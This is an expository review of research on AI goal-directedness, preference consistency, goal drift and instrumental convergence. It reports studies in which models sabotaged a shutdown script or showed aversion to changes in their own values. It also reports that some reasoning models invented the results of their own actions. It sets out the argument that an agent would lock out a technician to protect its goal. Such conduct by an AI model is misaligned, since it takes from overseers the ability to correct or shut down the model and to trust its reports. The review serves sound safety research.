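The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent.

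For example, an agent might succeed on 80 per cent of tasks that take an expert one hour, 50 per cent of those that take four hours and 20 per cent of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon is four hours. The agent may finish a four-hour task much sooner than an expert would, and it can't necessarily do everything a person can do in four hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

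In principle, better execution alone could produce such a rise. If each minute of an expert's work is one step and the agent can't repair a mistake, a one-hour horizon means one mistake in about 87 steps, and a 27-hour horizon means one in about 2,300. But better planning could also raise the horizon, since a good plan may need fewer steps or include checks. Greater effort could raise it too, if earlier models had been giving up too soon. The time horizon combines all three, so it can't show how much each contributed.

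The pattern of difficulty across tasks is some evidence against the pure execution account. If every minute carried the same risk of failure, an agent that completed half of all three-minute tasks would complete only about one in a thousand 30-minute tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A tenfold improvement from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The extra minutes in a half-hour task apparently add few new chances for an AI system to fail.

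According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. More accurate execution probably wouldn't help much with designing an evaluation, because the hard part is deciding what to measure. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks.

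Checkable tasks may also favour agents that make mistakes and then fix them. A programmer whose code fails a test knows that something is wrong and can try again, but someone who chooses a poor research question may not find out for months.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, but that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warned in March that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis, because the best models were solving most of the tasks then in use. Correcting one modelling error had lowered recent models' horizons by up to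 20 per cent. The new tasks, which were meant to be harder, don't separate the three abilities either.

### Making full use of ability

Everitt and colleagues tried to measure goal-directedness, which they defined as how fully a model uses the abilities it has. By this definition, an incompetent agent that does its best is fully goal-directed. Arike and colleagues had used a broader definition that includes competence, on the grounds that an incompetent agent is less dangerous.

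The measure compares three average scores on a task: the agent's actual score, the score it would get by acting at random, and the score that its abilities predict:

$$GD = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{predicted}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose acting at random would score 12, and researchers predict from an agent's abilities that it will score 18, but it scores 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 12) / (18 − 12), or about 0.67. A less able agent whose predicted and actual scores are both 14 has a goal-directedness of 1, even though it does worse on the task. A goal-directedness above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the agent's abilities.

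To predict a score, Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones and tested the model on those separately. All the tasks involved three, four or five virtual blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model has to measure the blocks first.
- Cognitive effort: divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The model knows the heights and only has to state its answer.
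- Plan and execute: divide the blocks in the same way, but build the towers as well. One action in five goes wrong at random, and one update in five includes an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

Each measurement of a block had a typical error of 10 per cent of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error was 0.8 centimetres for one measurement, 0.4 for the average of four and 0.2 for the average of sixteen. The researchers told the models that measurements were noisy and that they could measure a block more than once.

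To predict the model's performance on the first task, the researchers ask it to estimate the height of a single block and record how far off it is. They repeat this many times to get a range of typical errors. A simulation then adds errors from this range to the true heights of the blocks in the main task, picks the two blocks that now seem tallest, and records how tall a tower they really make. The average tower height over 10,000 simulations is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the main task as it did when asked only to measure.

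The study covered three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models, all available in spring 2025. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the results of their own actions, which made them hard to evaluate.

All eight models took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then built the towers without doing so. The towers were less even than they could have been. Because the model had written that more measurements were probably needed, ignorance is an unlikely explanation for skipping them.

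Goal-directedness differed from performance in the plan-and-execute task. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had very high goal-directedness because they executed plans about as well within the full task as they did in isolation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o executed plans almost perfectly in isolation but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness was lower. Longer conversations didn't explain why models did worse on larger tasks.

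The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. In another test, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through, and the model could either rebuild it or give up. Models' persistence mostly matched their goal-directedness, except among the Gemini models. These results suggest that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model across tasks. Everitt and colleagues also found that it was not strongly related to the models' abilities, which is evidence that the two are statistically separable. But the sample was small, with only eight models from three companies.

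Encouragement helped Gemini 2.0 Flash only a little on the information-gathering task. Its performance improved when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worsened when they told it that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it performed far below the level predicted from its abilities. If encouragement changes effort without changing ability, this is a small example of causal separability.

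Everitt and colleagues discuss several assumptions that the measure depends on. One is that the model understands how the smaller tasks fit together. If it doesn't, a failure of planning would look like a lack of effort. The models' written reasoning suggests that they nearly always had the right approach, but they needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best.

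The researchers also assume that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones. If it holds back on the small tasks too, they will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. In the earlier example, the agent might have been able to earn 20 instead of the predicted 18. Its true goal-directedness would then be (16 − 12) / (20 − 12) = 0.5. Models did worse within larger tasks, which supports the assumption that they try harder on small ones but can't show that they did their best on them.

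Finally, the study measures effort only towards the goal that the researchers set. Training may have given the models other goals that conflict with taking extra measurements, such as keeping their answers short. A model that stops after one measurement could still be making full use of its ability, but in pursuit of a mixture of goals.

*GDM paper*, a commentary on the study by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, points out that the best models were already close to the maximum. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95 per cent and GPT-4 above 70 per cent. Everitt and colleagues emphasise that most models fell short of full goal-directedness, though they accept that the best two came too close on some tasks for the researchers to be sure that those two did. Both descriptions are accurate, but the test can't show whether newer models are more goal-directed than the best two, because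 those two already score near the maximum. The commentary adds that the method works only for tasks that divide neatly into parts, where results on the parts predict the result on the whole. Writing a novel, for example, would be hard to evaluate this way.

### Beliefs and plans inside a model

A model that walks the wrong way through a grid may be making little effort or may be mistaken about where the goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that we can't tell which from its route without further assumptions. Arghal and colleagues therefore looked for signs of GPT-OSS-20B's beliefs and plans in its internal activity as well as its behaviour.

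They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what was in each square of the grid from the model's internal activity. It got about 70 to 75 per cent of the squares right. The map it recovered was blurred and often missing walls, but on average it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best if this map had been correct.

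On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on the recovered map. The figure ranged from 37 per cent in mazes to 88 per cent in grids with few obstacles. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's apparent failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That conclusion is plausible, but the percentages probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so some mistaken moves would count as correct even on an arbitrary wrong map. The recovered map also matched the model's moves less well overall, with 82.5 per cent of all moves correct on that map compared with about 87 per cent in the real grid. The researchers think this is because they reduced each blurred position to a single square. When they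 allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but a looser standard would have increased the number of matches in any case.

Another probe tested for plans by predicting the model's next ten moves all at once, because a probe that predicted them one at a time could have built a plan from its own earlier guesses. The best probe predicted the first move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time from activity before the model reasoned, and 66.5 per cent of the time from activity just after. Random guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

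For longer sequences, the earlier activity was more informative. The probe used it to predict the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. This is evidence that the model had some information about later moves before it began to reason, but random guessing is easy to beat. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that knew only the first move could do better by repeating it. The map's accuracy also fell after reasoning, from about 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the whole grid to the next step.

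It is less clear that the model uses the information that the probes found. The researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer at the positions the probes had used did not change the model's moves, as it should have if the model relied on that activity. Moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model's answer. The model may therefore not use the map that the probes recovered, just as the flight-recommending models did not use some of the information they had about their customers.

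## Consistent preferences and stable goals

Researchers who test planning and execution usually assume that the agent has a fixed goal. If a model wanders through a grid, for example, they may ask what it believed or how well it searched, but not whether it was trying to reach the same square throughout. Saying that an agent "has a goal" can mean any of three things: its choices at one time fit a single ranking of outcomes (preference consistency), it keeps the same goal through a long task and under pressure (goal stability), or it resists attempts to change its goal.

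Suppose a village council gives each of three librarians a year's book budget and asks for large-print books:

- Agnes is consistent. On any given day, her choices fit one ranking. But the ranking changes every month with the reviews she reads, and she doesn't mind when other people change it for her.
- Bruno is stable. He buys large-print books all year, whatever the sales reps tell him. But he prefers westerns to romances, romances to thrillers, and thrillers to westerns, so his choices fit no ranking. If the council asks for children's books instead, he will switch without complaint.
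- Carla is resistant. She fights every proposal to change her instructions. But by autumn she has forgotten them and is buying cookery books, and her choices between those go round in circles too.

The council would do best with Bruno. But his preferences are circular, so a bookseller could make money from him by charging a little for each swap around the circle, which is how a money pump works.

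### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models are consistent in the way that Agnes is. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate the probability that the model would choose one over the other.

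To turn these probabilities into utilities, they used a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome *o* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ<sub>o</sub> and variance σ<sub>o</sub>². The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is then:

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here *d* is the difference between the two means relative to their combined spread, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. Fitting the utilities means finding the means and variances that best match the observed choices. Choices like Bruno's can't be matched well. If he picks westerns over romances, romances over thrillers and thrillers over westerns,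 each 90 per cent of the time, no set of means can rank every kind of book above the one he picks it over.

The fitted utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger and more capable models. Circles also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples for the largest models. An agent that answered by tossing a coin would form circles in 25 per cent of triples, because the three choices in a triple can come out in eight ways and two of those are circles.

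Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models assigned gambles a utility closer to the average utility of their possible outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the fitted utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

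### Ties and edited options

An agent with no preference between two options can appear to have one if it is forced to choose. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this explained GPT-4o's ranking of countries. They asked it to compare the value of lives in every pair of 11 countries, using two rating scales. The four-point scale forced it to favour one country, and its answers produced a ranking. The five-point scale added a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose it every time.

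A model can be indifferent between options and still have consistent preferences, since a ranking can contain ties. The result therefore casts more doubt on the fitted utilities for countries than on the consistency of GPT-4o's preferences. It is also unclear which scale is more revealing. A model may have learned in training to say that all lives count equally, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o might deny favouring any country if asked outright. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so indifference doesn't directly explain why the forced choices implied a trade of ten lives for one.

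A stricter test of consistency is whether a ranking extends to new options. If you would choose a drug that eases a disease over a new park, you should also choose a drug that cures the disease over that park. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations of each, three better and three worse, to form a seven-step ladder. They kept the 100 ladders that passed several checks that the steps were clearly ordered. They then had models choose between each step and each of 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A consistent model should choose a better step over a given unrelated outcome at least as often as it chooses a worse step over that outcome.

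On average, the 16 model configurations kept the whole order in only 59.5 per cent of cases. When they chose directly between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. But when the alternative was something unrelated, a model sometimes chose the better step less often than the worse one.

The test is strict because a single dip on a ladder counts as a failure. If the six moves up a ladder were independent, a model that got each one right 92 per cent of the time would keep the whole order only about 61 per cent of the time. In a weaker test, a better step made a choice more predictable on about 95 per cent of the ladders. Most models therefore seem to have a rough ranking with many local mistakes.

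The test is also lenient because it would give full marks to a model that always preferred the park, however good the drug. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its choices varied unusually little from step to step, so its score may be partly due to ignoring the differences between steps.

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that consistency rises with size. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 did with it. Reasoning before answering made more difference:

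| Model | Order kept, reasoning off | Order kept, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The three GPT-5.4 models improved a lot, but GLM-4.5 got worse. The models were also more consistent about some subjects than others. With reasoning on, they kept the order in 89 per cent of cases about life and species, but in only 39 per cent about personal freedom and 43 per cent about religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in the text they learned from.

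These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. As models grow, a utility function can fit their choices among a fixed set of outcomes increasingly well and still fail to predict what they choose when one of the outcomes is slightly improved.

### The same choice in a different task

People usually give a language model a task, and its preferences may depend on that task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same choices in five settings. In four settings, the model chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. In the fifth, it answered the bare question that earlier studies had used. With 50 outcomes, this gave 122,500 choices per model.

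The broad order hardly changed. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two settings was 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Exchange rates moved more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any setting was 2.47 times the lowest. (The most extreme changes are less informative, because an exchange rate here is a ratio of utilities, and ratios swing wildly when one of the utilities is close to zero.)

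Sensitivity to the setting didn't shrink with ability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B the least. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI system's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

A separate experiment with Llama 3.3 70B showed that these differences were not just noise. The model compared countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the task significantly altered its choices in 37 per cent of tests, while rewording the question did so in 10 per cent and changing the randomness of its answers did so in 5 per cent.

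A person who argues one thing in a school essay and another on Reddit may be writing what each audience expects, without having changed her mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their results whether the model's preferences changed or its estimate of what the user wants did. Either way, a developer who measures a model's exchange rates in one setting can't rely on them in another.

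### Choosing an outcome and working for it

An agent that really wants an outcome should be willing to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the entries without knowing which version had produced each one.

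Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because entries written after a plea to work hard beat entries written without one 76.8 per cent of the time. The models did respond to the prize when winning would fund something harmful, as those entries won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no stated prize.

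The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or may not have connected an essay's quality with the outcome. But their choices about the same outcomes had been orderly enough to predict. A consistent ranking can therefore exist without directing effort, as a goal does.

Abels and colleagues found a similar gap in games about shared resources. Models showed less concern for other people and the environment when playing than when asked about their preferences, and they favoured their own payoff more. Their choices in one game still helped predict their choices in another.

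Models' preferences appear more consistent when their choices determine what they do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. Models were more likely to pick the shorter version when the tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when they were creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

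As in Mazeika and colleagues' study, more capable models had fewer circular preferences. For choices between questions, the correlation between capability and the frequency of circular preferences was −0.67. Part of this correlation comes from some models' tendency to pick whichever option comes first (or second). Because the options were in random order, a model that always picked the first would produce as many circular preferences as one that chose at random. When models with a strong order bias were excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions, but only −0.25, and not statistically significant, for professional tasks. Wang and colleagues reply that choices that depend on the order of the options are incoherent whatever the cause. That is fair if the aim is to predict behaviour, but a model that learns to ignore the order has not necessarily acquired a better-organised set of values.

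### Goal drift

All these experiments test choices at one time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a goal over a long task. Four models from 2024 were put in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the fund's companies. Every simulated quarter, the agent received news and share prices and could buy or sell. Some shares served its goal and others served a competing one, such as maximising profit.

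The researchers then pressured the agent with emails from unhappy investors, news of rivals doing well with the other strategy, and distracting technical questions. If it started to buy the wrong shares, they sent it news articles praising the change. None of these messages included an instruction to change its goal.

The drift score compares how each agent invests under pressure with how it invests without pressure. If an agent normally puts 80 per cent of its available money into shares that serve its goal, but only 60 per cent under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum. Uninvested money counts against the agent because the simulation includes repeated reminders to invest.

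When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. The researchers also tried more forceful instructions, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely. The amount of drift depended substantially on both the instructions and the model. All four models drifted to some degree, but in the hardest setting the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about the length of a novel.

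Some of the drift may have come from how the instructions were interpreted. A fund manager whose investors keep asking for lower emissions might reasonably conclude that the people she works for no longer want profit above all. She would still have the goal of following her instructions, but she would have changed her belief about what they require. The forceful wording leaves much less room for this interpretation.

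The drift also appeared in what the agents said their goals were, so it does not look like poor execution. An agent that bought the wrong shares by mistake would still name its original goal. Arike and colleagues found that drift went together with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the record as it got longer. Sinha and colleagues similarly found that a record full of mistakes leads a model to make more of them, although those mistakes were in arithmetic, whereas the pattern here was a strategy.

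In another version, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal first. For example, it might maximise profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its polluting shares. Agents drifted more after a longer temporary phase. This version tests whether an agent can drop a goal at the right time, so an agent that always kept pursuing its current goal would fail.

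Models have improved greatly at long tasks since then, and the time horizons that METR measures could hardly have grown so much if models regularly lost track of the goal. But METR's tasks aren't designed to tempt a model away from its goal, so they provide little evidence of how newer models would handle the emails in Arike and colleagues' study.

### Reasons to protect a goal

An agent that ignores emails from unhappy investors may still accept a new goal from whoever wrote its instructions. Mazeika and colleagues looked for resistance to such changes by asking models to compare various outcomes with futures in which their own preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. Zhou and Ackerman found that models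 did not work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly, which is another reason for caution.

Apparent resistance can also come from unclear instructions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a series of problems. In a follow-up, other researchers made it clear to the models that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing, and the resistance largely disappeared.

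The theoretical case for expecting agents to resist changes to their goals goes back to Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will*. Suppose a purchasing program's only goal is to maximize the number of large-print books a village will own. It predicts that it will buy 1,000 of them over the next ten years if it keeps this goal, but only 50 if the council reprograms it to buy children's books. The program judges both outcomes by its current goal, so it counts the change as a loss of 950 large-print books. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, and would give up as many as 950 books to do so, even though nobody gave it the goal of protecting its goals.

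The argument assumes that the program's goal covers outcomes after the change, and that the program can predict how it would behave with a different goal. A program whose goal ends on Friday has no reason to object to a new goal on Saturday. The argument also assumes that the goal does not include deference to the council. Bruno's goal is to buy whatever the council currently asks for, so new instructions do not conflict with it. Bostrom recognised other exceptions. For example, an agent might change its goals to make others trust it, or because it has preferences about which goals to have.

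In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object to the argument for goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The argument is supposed to apply whatever an agent's ends are, so it can use only means-rationality. But an agent is means-irrational only if it has an end and fails to take the necessary means to it. An agent that changes its goal can pursue the old goal until the change and the new one afterwards, so it never has an end that it fails to pursue.

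The obvious reply is that the program can act before its goal changes. Suppose the council's technician is coming at noon to change the goal, and the program could lock him out at eleven. At eleven its goal is still to get large-print books, and locking the door is a means to that goal. If it leaves the door open, it fails to take the means to an end it has at that moment. An agent that maximises expected utility would lock the door, because it evaluates every action with its present utility function, including actions that would alter its future goals.

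A defender of the objection can answer that if the program also gives up its goal at eleven, it again makes no mistake about means. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the program would give up the goal then. The objection shows that means-rationality doesn't forbid a goal from simply changing, but an agent that foresees the change while it still has the goal still has a reason to prevent it.

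When the investment agents drifted, their stated goals changed along with their purchases. An agent may have pursued its current goal competently at every step without ever having to decide whether to keep the old one. An agent can therefore be good at choosing means and still have an unstable goal.

### Goals that move with the clock

Some agents disagree with their future selves even when nobody interferes with them. In the discussion of convergent rationality, Krueger suggested that an agent with a finite horizon might have time-inconsistent preferences. This is true of an agent with a moving horizon, which always cares about the next five seconds, and Shah agreed that such an agent was less rational. Shah had first been thinking of an agent with a fixed horizon, whose preferences do not have this inconsistency. If it starts by caring about the next five seconds, then two seconds later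 it cares only about the remaining three.

For example, suppose that an agent that presses a button at second 4 loses one point immediately and gains ten points at second 7. At second 0, the moving agent cares only about what happens up to second 5, so it counts the loss but not the gain and plans not to press. At second 4, it cares about everything up to second 9, so it presses, even though it has learned nothing new. If it could jam the button at second 0 by giving up half a point, it would do so to avoid losing a full point later, and would miss out on a net gain of nine points. The fixed agent never presses, so it never has a reason to stop itself from pressing.

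The moving agent's choices at any one moment fit a single ranking. In a sense its goal is stable too, because the rule "care about the next five seconds" never changes, but the outcomes that the rule picks out do change. Whether the agent's goal has changed depends on whether we identify it with the rule or with the outcomes.

The argument for goal preservation gives such an agent a reason, at second 0, to stop its later self from caring about later seconds. Donald Hobson, another commenter, suggested that an agent that cares only about the next hour would build a helper that cares only about the first hour after its own creation. The helper would be time-consistent even though its maker was not. Krueger replied that a completely short-sighted agent, which optimises only its current decision and doesn't plan ahead, probably wouldn't build a helper except by accident. An agent therefore needs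 some ability to plan before it has a reason to correct its own inconsistency.

Krueger and Shah also disagreed about whether adding the time to an agent's description of its situation solves the problem. Shah pointed out that many ordinary preferences involve time, such as wanting ice cream within the next half hour, and that these become preferences about situations if the situation includes the time. Krueger objected that an agent never has direct access to the time, only an impression of it. Shah replied that the same is true of everything else an agent cares about, such as whether somebody has won an Olympic medal.

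Less extreme versions of the same conflict are common. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens. People tend to discount the future in this way too. Suppose an agent divides the value of money that is *n* months away by 1 + 0.1*n*. It values $1,000 in a year at about $455 and $1,500 in a year and a half at about $536, so it plans to wait for the larger sum. A year later, it can have the $1,000 immediately and values the $1,500, now six months away, at only about $938, so it takes the $1,000. An agent with an exponential curve would not change its mind, because a six-month wait would always reduce the value by the same proportion. Mazeika and colleagues did not observe such a reversal, because they asked about the future from a single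 point in time, but it would follow if a model kept applying the same hyperbolic curve as time passed.

### Plans that resist reconsideration

One way to deal with such reversals is to treat a decision as settled. Michael Bratman, who gives intentions their own role alongside beliefs and desires, argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that plans have their own norms. A person's plans should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. They should be coherent as means to ends, so someone who intends to fly to Rome needs to intend to get a ticket at some point. They should also be stable, so she shouldn't reopen a decision without good reason.

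Suppose a driver thinks Route 101 and Route 280 are equally good ways to reach San Francisco. The two routes have the same expected utility before she decides and, if nothing else has changed, afterwards. As long as switching has no drawbacks, she could change her mind every few minutes and still maximize expected utility. On Bratman's view, once she has settled on 101 she should normally stick to it, because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. A friend waiting at a café on 101, for example, can rely on her only if she keeps to her plan.

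The standard objection to sticking with a past decision is that deciding to do something doesn't by itself create a reason to do it. If 280 turns out to be better, the driver's choice of 101 an hour ago seems a poor reason to stay on it. Bratman answers that stability governs when to reconsider a decision, and doesn't make the chosen route any better. A habit of not reconsidering most decisions can serve a busy person well over a lifetime, even if it sometimes keeps her on the slower road. This makes stability a norm for agents with limited time and attention. An agent that could recalculate everything instantly and effortlessly would need it less, though it might still want to be predictable to others.

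Temptation is a harder case, because the agent's preferences temporarily change. In one of Bratman's examples, a pianist knows that a second glass of wine at dinner will spoil her performance that night. Before dinner she would rather not have it, at dinner she would rather have it, and afterwards she will be glad if she refused. Bratman argues that she can rationally stick to her plan if she would later be glad she did and would regret giving in. This would not help the agent that always cares about the next five seconds, because it never cares about the past and so has nothing to regret.

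Stable plans and stable goals also differ. If Route 280 closes, a driver taking it to San Francisco should change her plan but keep her goal. The investment agents that had spent longer on a temporary goal had more trouble returning to their original one, so sticking to an established plan led them away from that original goal.

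## Systematic error and random error

A driver can stick to her goal and her plan and still end up in the wrong town. If her error is systematic and she reaches the same wrong town every time, her passengers may suspect that she wanted to go there all along, whereas if it is random, she doesn't seem to be heading anywhere in particular. If the convergent rationality thesis is right, then as AI systems become more capable, their remaining mistakes should look less like random error and more like the pursuit of a goal that nobody intended.

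In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suspected the opposite, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He tested the idea with the help of 14 colleagues with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the participants knew the hypothesis.

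One group of raters ranked living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each of the three categories, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. At the same level of intelligence, the raters considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence, though not about intelligence. He suggested that people may understand fewer of a clever animal's actions, so a crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but appear less so. The question also combined several ideas, including how well one fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Someone who raises children, plays the cello and sits on the parish council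 has no single goal, but her activities need not interfere with each other. A thermostat would score higher than she would on the first criterion, but perhaps only the same on the second.

### Bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that measured coherence in the mistakes of language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, started from a standard result in statistics, which splits the average squared error into two parts:

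$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average result and the target, and variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose three people try to pour 200 millilitres of tea. Ann always pours 220, so her bias is 20, her variance is zero and her error is 400. Ben pours 180 half the time and 220 the other half. His bias is zero, but each cup is 20 millilitres away from his average, so his variance and his error are both 400. Cath alternates between 200 and 240, so her squared bias is 400, her variance is 400 and her error is 800.

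Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions *i* in a test:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Ann scores 0, Ben scores 1 and Cath scores 0.5. Someone watching Ann might conclude that she likes a fuller cup, but she may have the right goal and a false belief about the amount because the lines on her jug are in the wrong place. Ben's cups suggest that he is aiming for the right amount.

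Hägele and colleagues estimated bias and variance by giving each model the same task at least 30 times, rather than by training a model many times, as statisticians usually do. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and versions of Qwen3 with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would feel about being disconnected. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples before each question, so the variance includes sensitivity to those examples.

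### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions with longer reasoning. In the software tasks, its share also grew with the number of actions. On the science questions, bias and variance both increased with reasoning length, but variance increased faster.

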